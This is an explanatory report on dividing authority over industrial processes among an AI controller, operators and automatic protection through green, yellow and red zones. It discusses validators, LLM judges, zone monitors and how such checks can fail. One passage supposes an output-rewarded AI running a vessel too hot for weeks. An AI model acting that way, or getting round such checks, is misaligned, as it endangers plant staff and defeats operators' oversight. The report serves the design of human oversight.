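# Green and yellow operating zones in AI-run industrial control: when the AI acts alone and when a person must step in

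## How an industrial plant is controlled and what the zones mean

Green, yellow and red operating zones divide authority over an industrial process among an artificial-intelligence (AI) controller, control-room staff and the plant's automatic protection. In the green zone, the AI adjusts valves and other equipment without human approval. In the yellow zone, a person must approve the AI's action or take over. In the red zone, the plant disconnects the AI and automatic protection acts. The zone can change with conditions several times in one shift.

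Plants need a division like this because AI has begun to operate equipment as well as advise operators. At an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan, a machine-learned controller operates two valves on a distillation column, according to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, added AI functions to its standard CENTUM control system on 19 November 2026, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

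### A tank and the layers around it

Picture a storage tank ten metres high. A feed pump pushes liquid in through an inlet valve, and a second pump draws it off for the next unit. Operators want about five metres of liquid in the tank. Too little will wreck the second pump, and too much will spill. (The figures are invented; the equipment is ordinary.)

A sensor measures the height of the liquid. The target, five metres, is the setpoint. A controller compares the two, moves the inlet valve to shrink the gap, and measures again. This is feedback control, and its commonest form is PID control, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

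u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫e dt + K_d · de/dt

Here e is the error (setpoint minus measured height), u is how far the valve moves from its usual opening, and the three K values are constants that an engineer tunes. If K_p is 20 percentage points per metre and the tank is half a metre too full, e is −0.5 and the proportional term closes the valve by 10 points. If the outflow has changed permanently, the proportional term alone can leave the level above the setpoint. The integral term adds up past error and keeps closing the valve until the level returns to the setpoint. The derivative term responds to how fast the level is changing, so it corrects a fast rise more than a slow one.

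Advanced process control sits above the single loops. It usually takes the form of model predictive control, which Rockwell Automation describes as using live and forecast data to optimise the process within defined constraints. It might change the PID loop's setpoint to let the tank's level drift between four and six metres, so that the flow to the next unit stays steady. The distributed control system is the network of controllers and operator screens that runs and displays all these loops. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, places the operators' supervisory systems above the local controllers, and the controllers above the sensors and valves.

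Suppose the inlet valve sticks half open while the next unit slows down. The liquid in the tank rises, and the PID controller keeps signalling the valve to close, with no effect. At seven metres an alarm sounds, but it helps only if an operator notices it, finds the cause and acts. At eight metres an interlock stops the feed pump. An interlock is a fixed rule that overrides any command from the controller or the operator.

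If the pump keeps running, the safety instrumented system acts at nine metres by shutting its own valve. It also has its own sensor and logic, so a stuck valve or a false reading in the ordinary control system should not disable it.

These limits set a safe operating envelope, which LNS Research's *Autonomous Operations* defines as the range of conditions in which a process can run without damage or failure. For a real tank, the envelope would also cover temperature, pressure and the liquid's composition.

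### What a learned controller changes

An engineer wrote or tuned each of the rules described so far, and can work out beforehand which way each will push the process. In reinforcement learning, the software instead tries actions, in a simulator or on the process itself, and receives a numerical score for the results. For the tank, the score might fall as the liquid level moves away from five metres, and fall further with every abrupt valve movement. Over many trials, the software adjusts its own parameters so that it picks higher-scoring actions. The result is a policy, which is a function that takes sensor readings and outputs a valve position.

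Buyers hope that learned controllers will perform better than conventional ones. Yokogawa (2023) published a comparison in which its learned controller settled in about 10 minutes and an automatically tuned PID controller in about 30, but this was a vendor's test of its own product. Learning can also be quick. Yokogawa's algorithm needs 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing. In the new CENTUM release, the learned block runs inside the same field controller as the ordinary loops, and the operator follows it from the usual console as if it were a PID loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026).

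A PID controller and a learned policy may look alike on the screen, but they fail differently. A PID controller far from the conditions it was tuned for may react too hard or too slowly, but the direction of its proportional response is known. When there is too much liquid, for example, that response is to close the valve. A learned policy has no such assurance unless its designers build one in. It was trained to get good results within a certain range of conditions, called the trained region. If the feed never exceeded 50 cubic metres an hour in training and then reaches 80, the policy will still output a valve position. That position may be good, but the training results give no reason to think so.

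Sources disagree about how far a policy can stray from its training before it fails. LNS Research says a model cannot extrapolate at all. Yokogawa describes its control AI as "autonomously responding to unexperienced situations to a certain extent", in a definition reproduced in Gas Processing News' *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025). LNS Research's view is probably too strict, since learned functions often work tolerably well just beyond their data. But "a certain extent" is no use to an operator until someone has measured it for that plant. CISA also warns that a model may lose accuracy when it receives data that its training did not represent or when the production process changes.

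LNS Research attributes much of the difficulty to randomness, contrasting "probabilistic" AI with deterministic rules. That explanation fits language models better than it fits reinforcement-learning policies. Once its parameters are frozen, a reinforcement-learning policy can return the same output every time it gets the same readings. Its behaviour is still hard to predict because no engineer wrote the rule that produces it.

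A language-model agent raises both problems. It reads text, such as an alarm log and an operating procedure, and can issue commands through whatever software its owners connect it to, including a command to change the tank's setpoint. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models. The models can also fabricate plausible but false data. The guide concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. It reports that plants use predictive models in the operational layers and language models mostly on the business networks above them.

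Some suppliers keep agents in an advisory role. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes agents, launched in September 2026, that detect production problems and help staff resolve them. Other suppliers let AI suggestions reach the equipment, but only after a check. Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* describes software that checks each suggestion against the machine's state, the interlocks, permissions and plant rules before it reaches a programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that controls the machinery. Such software can block a forbidden command, but a permitted command can still be unwise, which is largely why the zones exist.

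### The three zones

Industry uses the colours loosely, and no standard appears to define them. "Zone" also has another meaning in plant networks, where an O'Reilly textbook uses "manufacturing zone" for a group of network levels. The definitions below are based on who may act.

The green zone is the set of conditions under which the AI may act without asking anyone. Even then, it may take only delegated actions, which are those it has authority to carry out, each limited in size and rate. For the tank, the green zone might require a liquid level between four and six metres, a familiar feed and healthy sensors. Within those conditions, the AI may move the inlet valve by up to five percentage points a minute. It has no authority over the interlock or the safety valve.

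The yellow zone is the set of conditions under which a person must approve the AI's action or take over control. When approval is required, the screen shows a proposal, such as "close the inlet valve from 40% to 32%", and the AI cannot carry it out until the operator accepts. Similarly, when a critical alarm reaches its limit at Chevron's El Segundo refinery, AI guidance puts recommended actions on the control console, according to ManufacturingTomorrow. In a takeover, the operator sets the valve directly or hands the loop back to the PID controller, and the AI's output no longer reaches the valve. Approval makes sense while the AI's calculation is still useful. If the feed has become something the AI never trained on, its proposals may be of little use, and takeover is the better choice.

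The red zone covers the conditions in which the plant disconnects the AI and automatic protection acts. The tank enters this zone by the time its level reaches eight metres, when the interlock stops the feed pump without waiting for approval. LNS Research also wants rule-based systems to take over at the boundary of the safe operating envelope.

The zone depends on more than the height of the liquid. A tank at exactly five metres belongs in yellow if the feed is unfamiliar to the AI, even when no alarm is sounding.

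Operators in the control room normally watch the AI even in the green zone, and they can interrupt it. This supervision differs from approval because the AI's action goes ahead if the operator does nothing, whereas an action that needs approval happens only if the operator agrees to it.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) calls an arrangement "human-in-the-loop" when the AI cannot complete a task without a person's confirmation. In a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, the AI works alone in normal conditions while a person supervises, corrects its decisions afterwards and steps in when something unexpected happens. One of the guideline's examples is an email spam filter. A person can recover a wrongly filtered message the next morning, but a spill from an overflowing tank can't be undone, so being able to interrupt the AI in a plant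 helps only if there is still time to do so. CISA cautions that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

People in the industry use these terms inconsistently. A Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that AI control still needs "a human in the loop", although Yokogawa's controller had run the ENEOS column without operator intervention. By Poretschkin and colleagues' definitions, that person is on the loop. Sundeep Ravande, head of the software firm Innovapptive, called the same kind of arrangement "supervised autonomy" and compared it to a self-driving car with an attentive person in the driver's seat.

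Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person whose only job is to approve a predetermined computation provides "a veneer of human oversight". They ask for a substantive argument for each system that the person can understand the situation and exercise judgment quickly enough, but they do not reject approval altogether. Relying on an operator to take over is no safer than approval by default, since the operator may fail to step in.

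### Zones and autonomy levels

Companies more often describe automation in levels. The best-known scale for process plants comes from ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, and runs from 0 to 5. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, the technology supplies information and people decide. Level 2 covers PID loops like the tank's. Level 3 adds programmed responses to foreseen abnormal conditions, such as a batch controller stopping production when a product is out of specification. People handle whatever the programmers did not foresee. At level 4, the system handles certain situations alone. For example, it might detect that a pump is about to fail, switch to the standby and notify the staff, who repair the first pump and return the system to autonomous operation. At level 5, the plant may need no human intervention.

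A level grades how a plant, or part of one, generally runs, while a zone applies to the conditions at a particular moment. No single level describes a unit that might operate at level 4 while the tank's AI works alone in green, then at level 1 an hour later, when the feed is unfamiliar and the operator approves each move.

ARC recognises that different units in one plant are likely to be at different levels, and its level 4 already refers to "certain situations", but it leaves others to specify them. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, a paper by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer from two associations of automation users, criticises ARC for describing its levels in general terms without specific information on how to implement them. The same gap appears when engineers apply the levels used for cars to plants. In Wiese's *Autonomous systems*, an article from the automation company ABB, the operator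 of a level 3 plant must be ready to take back control whenever the system requests it, but a zone boundary also has to specify what triggers that request.

Schneider Electric, which sells automation equipment, used ARC's scale in a survey of 400 energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries, published in March 2026. The executives put their organisations at an average of 3.52 and aimed for 4.02 by 2030, as Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* reports. Schneider also expressed these figures as roughly 70% and 80% autonomy. Those percentages match the level divided by five (3.52 ÷ 5 = 0.704), so they should not be read as the share of decisions or operating hours that machines handle alone.

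There are other reasons to be cautious about the average. ARC's levels are ranked descriptions, so the step from 2 to 3 is not necessarily equal to the step from 4 to 5. ARC's level 3 typically needs people available to deal with unexpected abnormalities, whereas in Schneider Electric's summary people are only informed of them. The scores are also based on what executives reported about their own companies. Automation Magazine reports the survey's finding that 8% of UK organisations had reached full autonomy, the lowest share in any country surveyed. If that is accurate, at least one organisation in thirteen in every surveyed country operates at a level where people may not need to intervene at all. This is hard to reconcile with the article in Chemical Processing, which reports that most chemical facilities still rely on some human oversight and in which one software supplier describes customers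 who work from paper binders and walkie-talkies.

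## What decides the zone: plant state, model competence and type of action

ARC's levels don't specify the trigger, which has to be something software can check. It depends on whether the process is inside its safe operating envelope, whether the AI is inside its trained region, and whether the AI has authority for the particular action.

The zone depends on plant state, model competence and type of action together. A tank at a safe five metres still belongs in yellow if its feed is unfamiliar to the AI, such as a new supplier's liquid that foams. A tank about to spill at nine metres also belongs in yellow, even if the AI has practised on thousands of simulated overflows. A list of permitted actions is not enough either, because the effect of an action depends on when it happens. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* gives the example of stopping a machine,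 which may be harmless during a planned changeover and disastrous during a time-sensitive process.

Many engineers cover both plant state and model competence with one concept borrowed from automated driving, the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines it as the set of conditions under which an AI-based system should function safely, and adds that experts traditionally draw it up by hand early in development. But knowing that a system has left its domain doesn't tell control room operators what went wrong, and the right response depends on the cause. A familiar process nearing a limit needs quick action, whereas a steady process with an unfamiliar feed needs a different controller.

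### Safe or unsafe, trained or untrained

LNS Research keeps the two apart by crossing them in a grid. The tank examples below are additions.

| Plant and AI | Example on the tank | Control that LNS Research prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and trained | 5 m, usual feed | The AI may run in a closed loop, moving the valve without approval |
| Safe but untrained | 5 m, foaming feed | Deterministic control, "supervised learning" or a human in the loop; closed-loop AI not recommended |
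| Unsafe but trained | 8.5 m, in a kind of overflow the AI practised on | Deterministic systems act; the plant may record the AI's advice but not carry it out |
| Unsafe and untrained | 8.5 m, foaming feed | No closed-loop AI, ever |

The grid is a consultancy's design rule, and LNS Research offers no plant trials to support it. LNS Research also gives two differing versions of its prescriptions. For the unsafe but trained case, one version bars the AI from closing the loop, while the other requires only guardrails and restricted autonomy. The stricter version matches the red zone as defined here.

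LNS Research starts by assuming that every state is unsafe until someone has shown otherwise. Engineers then draw the safe operating envelope, and only then mark out what the training data covers. This order is sensible because a team that starts from the data can easily treat whatever the plant has done before as acceptable, and a plant's history usually includes some near misses.

### A safe plant and an untrained AI

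LNS Research considers the risk low when the plant is safe but the AI is untrained, though it is low only for the moment, because the AI's own actions can move the process out of its safe state. If foam makes the level sensor read high, the AI will close the inlet valve to correct an excess that does not exist, and the tank may drain until the outflow pump runs dry.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratories in which AI plans and runs the experiments, uses a stricter test. It defines the safety envelope as the region in which every permitted control action is certain to keep the system within valid operation. By this test, the tank at five metres is safe only if no action the AI is allowed to take could push it past a limit. Tight limits on the size and rate of each action therefore make an unfamiliar feed less dangerous, though they do not improve the AI's choices.

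The operator also can't rely on the AI to sound unsure when it is wrong. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a paper on large research facilities, warns that purely data-driven agents may produce "confident hallucinations" outside their training. It calls for control to return to people once conditions leave the defined domain. This is another reason for the operator of the foaming tank to take over rather than approve the AI's proposals, because someone who sees only a proposed valve position can't tell whether the AI has mistaken foam for liquid.

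An AI kept away from foaming feed will never learn to handle it. LNS Research probably mentions supervised learning for this reason, although that is a training method and cannot run a valve by itself. The PID controller or an operator could run the tank on the new feed for some weeks while the plant logs the results. Engineers could then use those results to retrain and test the AI, so yellow would be temporary for that feed.

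### An unsafe plant and a trained AI

The opposite case is harder to accept. Suppose the level reaches 8.2 metres and the interlock stops the feed pump, which forces the upstream unit to shut down for a day. The AI has met this situation many times in simulation and calculates that speeding up the outflow pump would have brought the level down in four minutes with no shutdown. The rule still bars the AI from acting, even though it may well be right.

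A tank seldom reaches eight metres while its valve, sensor and controller all work as designed. Something has probably broken, and it may be the valve that the AI would move or the sensor that it reads. The AI was trained only on faults that its simulator could represent, so when the plant leaves its envelope, that is some evidence that the AI has left its trained region too. The interlock needs only one level reading and a pump that stops when the power is cut. This is a better reason not to rely on the AI there than the one LNS Research gives, which is that nobody can guarantee the outcome of a probabilistic system. "Probabilistic" is a poor description of a learned policy with frozen parameters.

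Some of the resulting shutdowns will be needless. Engineers can record the AI's advice and replay it in a simulator afterwards, though a replay cannot prove what the real tank would have done. If the AI's advice keeps proving better in the replays, the plant can give the AI more authority earlier, at 6.5 metres for instance, without changing the interlock.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use AI in that earlier stretch, for faults that the plant's programmed logic does not cover. Operators now have to work out for themselves how to reach a safe mode without triggering a shutdown. In the scheme described, a language model receives the fault, the plant's state and relevant engineering documents, and proposes a recovery action. Separate software, the validator, accepts or rejects the proposal.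 If the proposal is rejected, the model gets the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, control passes to an engineered fallback.

The validator can check a proposed action symbolically or by simulation. A symbolic check compares the proposal with a map of the plant to confirm that the named valve exists and the next operating mode is reachable. It is fast, but it would pass a temperature setpoint that the cooling system lacks the capacity to reach. A simulation check can catch that error because it tests the action on a digital model set to the plant's current state, but it takes longer. A model fitted to normal running may also be as unreliable during an unusual fault as the AI it is checking. The tutorial supplies two simulated plants for testing such designs and reports no performance figures.

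The AI in this loop acts without human approval, but only within a set of actions that a separate software validator has checked. The interlocks and the safety instrumented system can still override it. Whether an owner should treat this as green depends mostly on how good the validator is.

*Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) reports that an AI agent from Honeywell, which sells control systems, "autonomously identified and corrected abnormal situations" with minimal oversight in a pilot at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. An abnormal situation can still be inside the envelope. Honeywell (2026) says the product mitigates abnormal situations before they happen, and its predictions in several pilots came 5 to 10 minutes ahead of alarms on average. On the tank, the alarm at seven metres comes well before the interlock at eight. An agent that acts before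 the alarm is probably still working in a safe plant, which LNS Research's rule allows if the AI has trained for the situation.

### Sorting actions by risk and novelty

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that designers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its capability. Someone at a plant therefore has to write down which actions the AI may take, however capable it is. Several schemes exist for sorting these actions.

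The simplest way to decide the zone is by the consequences of the action. In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Honeywell's Russ Ford contrasts a logbook update, which an agent might make alone, with a change to a critical production process, which could need explicit authorisation. Ford would also keep people involved in emergencies, novel situations and any change to the operating envelope.

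Other schemes classify actions by whether someone can undo them. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for computer-security teams, lets its agent gather information freely, places reversible steps such as quarantining an inbox in a middle tier, and blocks irreversible steps until an analyst approves them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) rates a network repair as low-risk if there is a well-tested way to reverse it, and as high-risk if its side effects may appear much later.

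In a process plant, the reversibility of an action should be judged by its effect on the process, even when the equipment itself can be moved back. *SENTINEL-RL* classes disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although somebody can plug it back in, presumably because the lost service cannot be recovered. Similarly, an operator can close a valve seconds after the AI opens it, but if the wrong liquid has gone into the tank, the whole batch may be spoiled.

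*The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by both risk and novelty. The agent proceeds with low-risk actions that resemble many it has completed before, such as reordering parts. For moderately risky or unfamiliar actions, it pauses for a quick confirmation. When either risk or novelty is high, it escalates to a person, who reviews the case before anything happens. Panigrahi, whose company sells software to manufacturers, also argues against requiring approval for everything, because people who must sign off on every minor change start approving by reflex. In this report's terms, "pause" and "escalate" are both yellow, but escalation involves more scrutiny. The scheme has no red zone, so it cannot replace a rule based on the state of the plant.

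*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a system in which a language model judges requests from other software agents. It approves a request automatically only if the request's risk and the judge's uncertainty are both below set thresholds. In an illustrative case, an agent requests permission to restore a database, which has a risk score of 7.0 out of 10, and to change a firewall rule, which scores 9.5. The whole request takes the higher score, so including a safer step doesn't lower it. The request goes to a human analyst because its risk of 9.5 exceeds the threshold of 8.0 and the judge's uncertainty of 0.75 exceeds the threshold of 0.6. The uncertainty figure is the weak point because it comes from the judge's own confidence. A model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases, so a plant needs an independent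 way to measure how unfamiliar a case is.

The evidence so far supports letting language models take very little physical action on their own. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, a lower-risk setting than a chemical plant. Four had reached a pilot and none reported sustained operation. The review judged no study ready for industry to adopt now, three ready for near-term trials and 63 fit only for research. The uses it recommends trying are mostly clerical or advisory, such as tidying the names of data points and answering operators' questions from equipment manuals.

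### Green as an overlap

The AI may act alone only where all three conditions hold at once:

green(x, a) ⇔ x ∈ S and x ∈ T and a ∈ D(x)

Here x is everything known about the plant at that moment, including the feed and sensor health, and a is the action. S is the safe operating envelope minus a margin, T is the trained region, and D(x) is the set of delegated actions under those conditions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses the same structure for office software. There, an agent complies only if, at every step, its action is permitted, the subject is one it may reason about, and every invariant and regulatory rule holds.

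S is the region where several separate limits are all met. *Safe-SDL* writes each limit as a function h that must be zero or more. If L is the tank's level and the green band runs from four to six metres, the functions are h₁ = 6 − L and h₂ = L − 4. At 6.5 metres, h₁ is −0.5, so the tank is out of green even though h₂ is 2.5. Averaging the two would hide this, because they always add up to 2 and so average 1 at every level, even when the tank is overflowing. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* applies the same principle to choosing repairs, weighing impact against risk only among actions that have passed every hard check.

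The table applies the rule to five actions on the tank.

| Conditions and proposed action | Plant state | AI trained for it? | Action delegated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 m, usual feed: close the inlet valve by 3 points over a minute | Inside green band | Yes | Yes | Green: the AI acts |
| 5.3 m, usual feed: divert the inflow to a tank holding another product | Inside green band | Yes | No | Yellow: the operator approves or refuses |
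| 5.0 m, foaming feed: close the inlet valve by 3 points | Inside green band | No | Yes | Yellow: the operator or the PID controller takes over |
| 6.8 m, usual feed: close the inlet valve by 5 points over a minute | Outside green band, inside envelope | Yes | Yes | Yellow: the operator approves or takes over |
| 8.2 m, simulated in training: keep the feed pump running and speed up the outflow | Outside envelope | Yes | No | Red: the interlock stops the pump; the plant only records the advice |

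Diverting the inflow is in the yellow zone even though the tank is steady and the AI's model covers the feed, because nobody can separate the two products once they have mixed. While the operator considers the request, the AI can keep making small adjustments to the inlet valve, so a controller may be in the green zone for one action and the yellow zone for another at the same time.

The move at 6.8 metres may look overcautious, since closing the valve is clearly the right direction. D depends on x to allow for such cases. An owner could extend the green band to seven metres but delegate only closing moves above six. The AI would then act sooner on a rising level, but engineers would have a more complicated rule to test.

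Actions that each pass a check can still add up to a large movement. At five percentage points a minute, ten permitted moves take a half-open valve to fully open in ten minutes. D therefore needs a limit on the total movement over a period as well as on each step.

### Operating states on electricity grids

Grid engineers tied control to the state of the system long before plants had learned controllers. *The Adaptive Reliability Control System* (Dy Liacco, 1967) divided operation into three states. In the preventive state, which most engineers called normal, every customer has power and the aim is to keep it on at minimum cost. The emergency state begins when, for example, equipment exceeds its emergency rating or the frequency starts to fall towards a dangerous value. Stopping the decline then matters more than cost. In the restorative state, some customers have lost power and the aim is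 to reconnect them safely and as quickly as possible.

Automatic controls act in all three states. Dy Liacco believed that the need for speed and correctness would "practically rule out manual action" in critical emergencies. The operator works with computers at a higher level, adjusting the settings and logic of the automatic controls to handle events their design had not allowed for. As in the yellow zone, people deal with unfamiliar situations, but they do so by adjusting the automation rather than approving each of its actions.

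Later engineers refined the states. *Operating under stress and strain* (Fink and Carlsen, 1978) sets out control objectives for different levels and types of emergency. *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (Balu, Bertram and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes the normal state from an alert state and describes how operators check for hidden weakness by working through a list of credible failures. If any one of these failures would cause an emergency, the operators act before it happens.

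European law now defines five states for a transmission grid, set out in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017). The grid is normal when it is within its limits and would remain so after any failure on a prepared list, once the operator had taken remedial action. It is on alert when voltages and power flows are within limits but, for instance, one listed failure would push them past those limits despite remedial action. It is in an emergency once a limit is broken. It is in blackout when the operator's area has lost more than half of its demand, or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes. Restoration starts when the operator begins to carry out its restoration plan during an emergency or blackout.

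The alert state that power-grid operators use would be worth copying in plants. On LNS Research's grid, a tank at five metres with its usual feed counts as safe and trained, even if the standby outflow pump is out for repair. If the running pump then failed, the tank would start to fill with no spare pump to empty it. Under the power-grid operators' rule, that risk would take the tank out of the green zone.

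The grid also enters the emergency state if the operator's essential tools, such as those for monitoring the grid, are unavailable for longer than 30 minutes, even if power is flowing normally. This is the closest the European rules come to a test of the controller's competence. It covers whether the operator can monitor the grid and act on it, but the rules have no equivalent of a trained region.

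The transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage grid, stays in charge throughout. According to the full text on EUR-Lex, it must determine the system's state in real time and test the listed failures at least every 15 minutes. In the normal and alert states, it takes remedial actions, such as adjusting transformers or changing power stations' output, and assesses the effects with the users concerned. In an emergency, it can also activate its defence plan. Outside the normal and alert states, it has to coordinate remedial actions only "to the extent possible", and the connected users affected must carry out its instructions. After a blackout, it carries out the restoration plan. Automatic protection works alongside the operator to keep disturbances from spreading. Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, describes a similar split, in which events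 push the system into worse states and operators bring it back. The scheme is in daily use, and Elia tells the public on its *System State Notifications* page when Belgium's grid enters an emergency, blackout or restoration state.

Unlike AI zones, which change who is in control, grid states change the operator's aims and powers. The *Smart Grid Traffic Light Concept* (2015), from the German energy and water industry association BDEW, is closer to AI zones because authority shifts with the colour. It covers the local networks that deliver power to homes and businesses. In green, companies trade electricity freely while the network operator monitors. In amber, the operator expects or detects a bottleneck and calls on suppliers that have contracted to adjust consumption or generation for payment. In red, the system's stability is at risk, and the operator sends control signals directly to the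 equipment. BDEW notes that ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, uses colours differently, to describe the condition of the network and the operators' capacity to act.

In amber, the network operator buys a service and does not vet each trade, so amber is not an approval stage. The operator uses forecasts to set a colour for each network segment and period, and customers in an amber segment who have no contract to provide the service notice no difference from green. Red depends partly on the type of action, since amber or green becomes red as soon as the operator has to use measures outside the market to keep the system stable. In AI zones, by contrast, the colour is set first and determines what the controller may do. BDEW (2017) still presented the concept as a model for discussion, so it is a precedent for how to design zones but offers no evidence of how well they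 work.

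## Placing the boundary so that a person has time to act

A green band that ends at six metres leaves two metres before the interlock stops the feed pump. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the tank can fill and how long an operator needs to take over. Process engineers have long done a similar calculation to set alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a plant that installs an AI controller already has most of the figures.

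### The limits a plant already has

The outermost figure is the equipment's design limit, such as the highest pressure a vessel is designed to hold. The vessel would fail somewhere above that pressure, but nobody knows exactly where, so *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) treats the design limit as the point where the accident happens.

The safety instrumented system shuts equipment down at the trip point, which must be far enough inside the design limit for the shutdown to finish before the process reaches that limit. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) shows how engineers choose a trip point, using the example of a steam line cooled by a water spray. In a simulation of one spray failure, the steam levelled off at 393°C, so the engineers proposed a trip at 400°C, just above the highest temperature that fault could produce. They then simulated a total loss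 of spray water, in which the temperature rose quickly past 400°C, to check that the trip would still act in time. They estimated that it would take 15 to 60 seconds to respond, including up to 40 seconds of delay from the temperature sensor's protective sheath and up to 18 from the valve.

The standard for these systems, IEC 61511, requires each trip to act within the "process safety time", which runs from the original failure to the accident. Ed Marszal, who sits on the standard's committee and heads the consultancy Kenexis, argued in a January 2025 podcast that this period starts too early. If a reactor's cooling pump fails, the coolant keeps flowing for a while, the reactor warms through its normal range, and the sensor's sheath has to heat up too. Minutes may pass before the reading reaches the trip point, and the trip can't act during that time. The committee plans to count only from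 the moment the sensor could set off the trip. In February 2026, the standard's publisher was still selling the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

Engineers also disagree about how much spare time to allow. InstMC's *SIF Response Time* examines a common rule of thumb that the trip should take less than half the time available, in case its response slows down. Marszal says the trip only has to be faster than the accident. A person's response varies far more than a valve's, so the case for spare time is stronger when the safeguard is an operator.

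Alarms are set further inside the safe range than automatic valve actions, because people respond more slowly. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) gives the International Society of Automation (ISA) definition of an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The corresponding international standard, the IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), divides that response into detecting, diagnosing and responding. An alarm must leave the operator enough time for all three steps, or it serves only as a notification.

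Integrity operating windows guard against slower damage, such as corrosion. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584 (API, 2021) defines them as limits on process variables that can affect equipment if operation strays outside them for a predetermined period. Engineers derive them from what is known about how each piece of equipment degrades. *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (Inspectioneering, 2020) describes three kinds. Equipment typically deteriorates within hours to days beyond a critical limit and within weeks to months beyond a standard limit, while informational limits track longer-term damage. As an example of a critical limit, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives acidic conditions at the top of a crude-oil distillation tower, which can corrode the metal rapidly.

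These windows matter because an AI controller rewarded for higher output could run a vessel slightly too hot for weeks without coming near an alarm or a trip. The operator would have plenty of time to take over, but the AI should still lose its authority to continue. The zone monitor, the software that decides which zone applies, must therefore track the hours spent outside a window as well as the current temperature.

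RP 584 has its own coloured diagram. Green means conditions in which equipment should reach its best design life, and yellow means conditions that could shorten that life without an immediate safety risk, according to Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024). Operators who see both colour schemes on one screen could easily confuse them.

### Working back from the top of a tank

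Akintoye and Harrow recount how a failed level sensor at the Buncefield oil depot in England kept a tank's high-level alarm silent. An independent switch then failed to stop the inflow, and the tank overflowed and exploded. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group responded with *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which sets each level in a tank by multiplying the fastest filling rate by the time needed to stop the flow.

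One of its examples is a tank 22 metres high with a floating roof. The roof needs clearance, so the tank counts as full at 20.4 metres. At the maximum inflow of 1,100 cubic metres an hour, the level rises 2.43 metres an hour. The tank has no automatic trip, so everything depends on people. The company timed its staff in emergency exercises and adopted a cautious ten minutes for all its tanks. In ten minutes the level rises 0.4 metres, and the company works down from the top in steps of that size:

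| Level | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 20.4 m | The tank is full |
| 20.0 m | An independent alarm gives the last chance to stop the flow |
| 19.6 m | The ordinary high-level alarm sounds |
| 19.2 m | Staff stop the transfer in normal running |
| 18.8 m | A warning tells staff to get ready |

Another example allows only five minutes to respond to an alarm on a tank with an automatic trip as backup. But Akintoye and Harrow cite EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, as setting a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes when a safety case relies on the operator. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) assumes that operators succeed nine times in ten only if they have more than 20 minutes, clear indications, proper training and no breaks in monitoring.

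The gap between five and ten minutes comes partly from the task. Closing one valve from the control room after a familiar alarm takes less time than working out why a distillation column is overheating. But the five-minute figure is a claim, and only the ten-minute figure was timed. Even a timed exercise makes staff look faster than they would normally be if they know it is coming. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* tells engineers to allow for new operators, and for experienced ones who have never seen that particular alarm.

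### The margin around the green zone

Applied to an AI controller, the same method gives the highest level at which the AI may still act alone:

G = L − r × (t_d + t_h + t_a) − e

L is the limit the operator must keep the process from reaching, and r is the fastest credible rate of rise. The detection time t_d is how long the zone monitor takes to detect the problem and alert someone. The takeover time t_h is how long that person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, and t_a is how long the action takes to have an effect. The sensor may be reading too low by as much as e. For a lower limit, such as a tank running dry, the margin is added to L instead of subtracted.

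The assumed rate of rise has to be the fastest that a plausible failure could cause, such as the inlet valve sticking wide open while the outflow pump stops. If the AI's permitted moves could raise the level faster, that faster rate should be used instead. Takeover may also take longer than an ordinary alarm response, because an operator who has not been controlling the tank may first have to reconstruct the AI's last few moves.

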